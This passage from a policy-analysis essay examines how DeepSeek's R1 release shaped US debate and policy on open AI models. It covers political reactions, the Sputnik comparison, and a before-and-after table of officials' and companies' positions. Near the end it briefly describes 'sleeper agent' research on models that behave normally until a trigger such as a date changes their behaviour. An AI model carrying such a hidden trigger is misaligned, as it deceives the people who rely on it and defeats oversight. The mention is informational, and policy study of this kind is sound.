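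Trump did not sound much like a China hawk when he first discussed DeepSeek. He told House Republicans on 27 January that it should be "a wake-up call for our industries", but according to The Hill's *Trump* he also thought it could be "very much a positive development". Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, reported his hope that Americans would find the same cheap method and avoid "spending billions and billions". When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, Trump said no and added, "I view that as a very good development, not a bad development." Bresnick expected national-security officials to be less pleased, and the attempt to put DeepSeek on the Entity List soon proved him right.

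These remarks make it unlikely that fear of R1 drove the president towards open models. DeepSeek may have had more influence on the Action Plan's section about open models, which appeared six months later and used the argument from standards. But the election had brought people who already favoured open models, such as Sriram Krishnan, into the White House. A Democratic administration would have faced the same Chinese model, and might have kept NTIA's plan to monitor open models and restrict them if necessary. The election therefore probably shaped the government's response more than R1 did, though R1 gave the government a stronger reason to respond.

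### An argument that already existed

The case for competing with Chinese open models predates R1. In June 2024 CNAS, a Washington security think tank, promoted a commentary warning that Chinese start-ups had begun to "win the open source AI race" and could spread authoritarian values through their models (CNAS 2024). NTIA and Mark Zuckerberg made related arguments that July. In response to worries about China's use of Llama, Just Security published a similar argument that limiting American open models would be "disastrous for the country's national security", partly because China already had good models.

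Jared Dunnmon's paper calling for American open models helps separate the effect of DeepSeek's work from that of the market panic. DeepSeek prompted the paper, and one version is dated 20 January 2025, a week before the sell-off. R1 came out that same day, so DeepSeek's earlier models more likely prompted it. At least one specialist was therefore responding to DeepSeek's work before most of Washington had heard of the company.

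Third Way's *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025) appeared on 30 January, three days after the sell-off. Think tanks rarely research and write a full report in three days, so Third Way had probably done much of the work before the sell-off. If so, DeepSeek made that week a good time to publish it.

Other Chinese companies would probably have forced the same debate before long. *A "DeepSeek Moment"?* (Pajot, 2025) lists recent models from Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot whose developers said they matched or beat American ones in some areas. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in July 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than DeepSeek's. Without R1, hawks might have reached the same conclusion several months later and with less publicity, but most of them would have had little reason to reach it if there had been no strong Chinese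 open models.

### What the Sputnik comparison explains

Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many others used the same comparison. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The shock in the United States led to the creation of NASA the following year.

The comparison explains the attention well. Both events showed the public, in an easily understood way, that a rival could do something Americans had considered their own strength. V3 had attracted little attention a month earlier, before DeepSeek's app became popular and share prices fell.

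Pajot thought that the developer's nationality mattered more than its technical achievement. He pointed out that American researchers had built an open reasoning model for less than $50 and almost nobody had noticed. The example is a little unfair, since for that price they could only have adapted an existing model. But he is probably right that an American R1 would have alarmed Washington much less.

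The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* made a serious case for the Sputnik comparison, arguing that R1 had matched American models with a tiny fraction of the available chips and that export controls no longer tightly constrained Chinese AI. Both claims relied on the early belief that DeepSeek had very little hardware, which later estimates contradicted. The article also argued from standards, comparing a language model to a phone's operating system. That argument is better because it could hold even if R1 was not a technical breakthrough.

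In other ways the comparison is misleading. Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Pajot described R1 as an improvement on existing technology that had not endangered American leadership. Anyone could also copy R1, and American cloud companies were soon offering it to customers, while Americans had no way to use Sputnik.

Trump announced the $500 billion infrastructure project six days before the market fell, so it did not follow the shock the way NASA followed Sputnik. The clearest public spending on open models, the award to the Allen Institute for AI, did not come until August.

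Pajot worried that large American technology companies would use the panic to demand deregulation or more power. Talk of a new Sputnik suited that purpose, because people who believe they are losing a race are less likely to ask who benefits from faster AI development.

### Changed minds, new audiences and convenient reasons

Nohrstedt, in *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, notes that scholars commonly explain policy change after a crisis as people using the crisis to promote beliefs and interests they already had. He proposes that such change is often less deliberate. Deciding which explanation fits DeepSeek requires comparing what the same people wanted before and after R1.

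| Person or company | Before R1 | After R1 | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | 2024: worried most about the spread of open models | 28 January 2025: wanted more American open-source work | Changed his recommendation |
| Josh Hawley | 2023: criticised Meta for letting LLaMA spread | 29 January 2025: proposed cutting AI ties with China | Gave an existing view an audience |
| Mark Zuckerberg | July 2024: expected open models to become the standard | 29 January 2025: wanted that standard to be American | Gave an existing view an audience, and helped Meta |
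| OpenAI | March 2024: wanted both open and closed models | March 2025: wanted both, to help America compete | Gave it new reasons |
| Dario Amodei | Early January 2025: supported chip controls | Late January 2025: thought R1 strengthened the case for them | Gave an existing view an audience |

It is easiest to tell that someone has changed their mind when they recommend something new that goes against their own interests. Schmidt recommended something new, but he was a major investor in technology, so it is not clear that he stood to lose by it. Moolenaar's position changed more slowly. By the time he recommended building an American alternative, his committee had seen how widely American businesses used Qwen and Kimi, so DeepSeek was probably only the start of what persuaded him. R1 gave most other hawks another reason to pursue an aim they already had.

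Open-source advocates mainly gained an audience. They recommended the same thing before and after R1, and the argument from standards already existed, but more people in Washington now had a reason to listen. Some companies also gained a convenient justification for what they already wanted. Under the framework, self-interest matters more to groups organised to make money than to groups organised around a cause, and Sabatier cites a study of offshore oil leasing that found this pattern. Meta's turn to a closed model in April 2026 fits the pattern, as does Nvidia's response to R1. Nvidia praised DeepSeek and stressed that such work could comply with export controls. Two months later, Pajot reported that the company was lobbying hard to narrow those controls.

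R1 probably influenced what OpenAI released more than what it believed. Altman criticised his own past decisions when he admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history", which is some evidence that he had reconsidered. But competition from a free model also gave him a commercial reason to say it, and Nolan reported that he had already promised to bring some releases forward in response to R1. When OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later, it kept its best model closed.

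There is little sign that leading safety advocates changed their minds about the danger of irreversible release. R1 mostly gave them a new example. Tim Fist, for instance, warned in testimony to Congress that agents built on DeepSeek's models could endanger American organisations. He cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular date, changes their behaviour. Helen Toner's proposal to use the delay before a capability spreads fits a world with strong Chinese open models. Without a comparable statement from before R1, though, it doesn't show that she changed her view.

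Researchers could get better evidence by finding the organisations that commented both to NTIA in 2024 and to the White House in 2025, and recording their recommendations separately from their reasons. If most resembled OpenAI, R1 changed the organisations' arguments more than the policies they wanted. If many security organisations went from requesting limits on open models to requesting more American ones, it would be more likely that they had changed their minds.

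That comparison would still mix DeepSeek's influence with the election's. Statements made between Trump's victory in November 2024 and R1's release in January would help, because the speakers knew who would be president but had not yet seen the model. Countries that kept the same government through those months, such as Britain, offer another check. If hawks there also began to favour open models early in 2025, the change of administration in Washington is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
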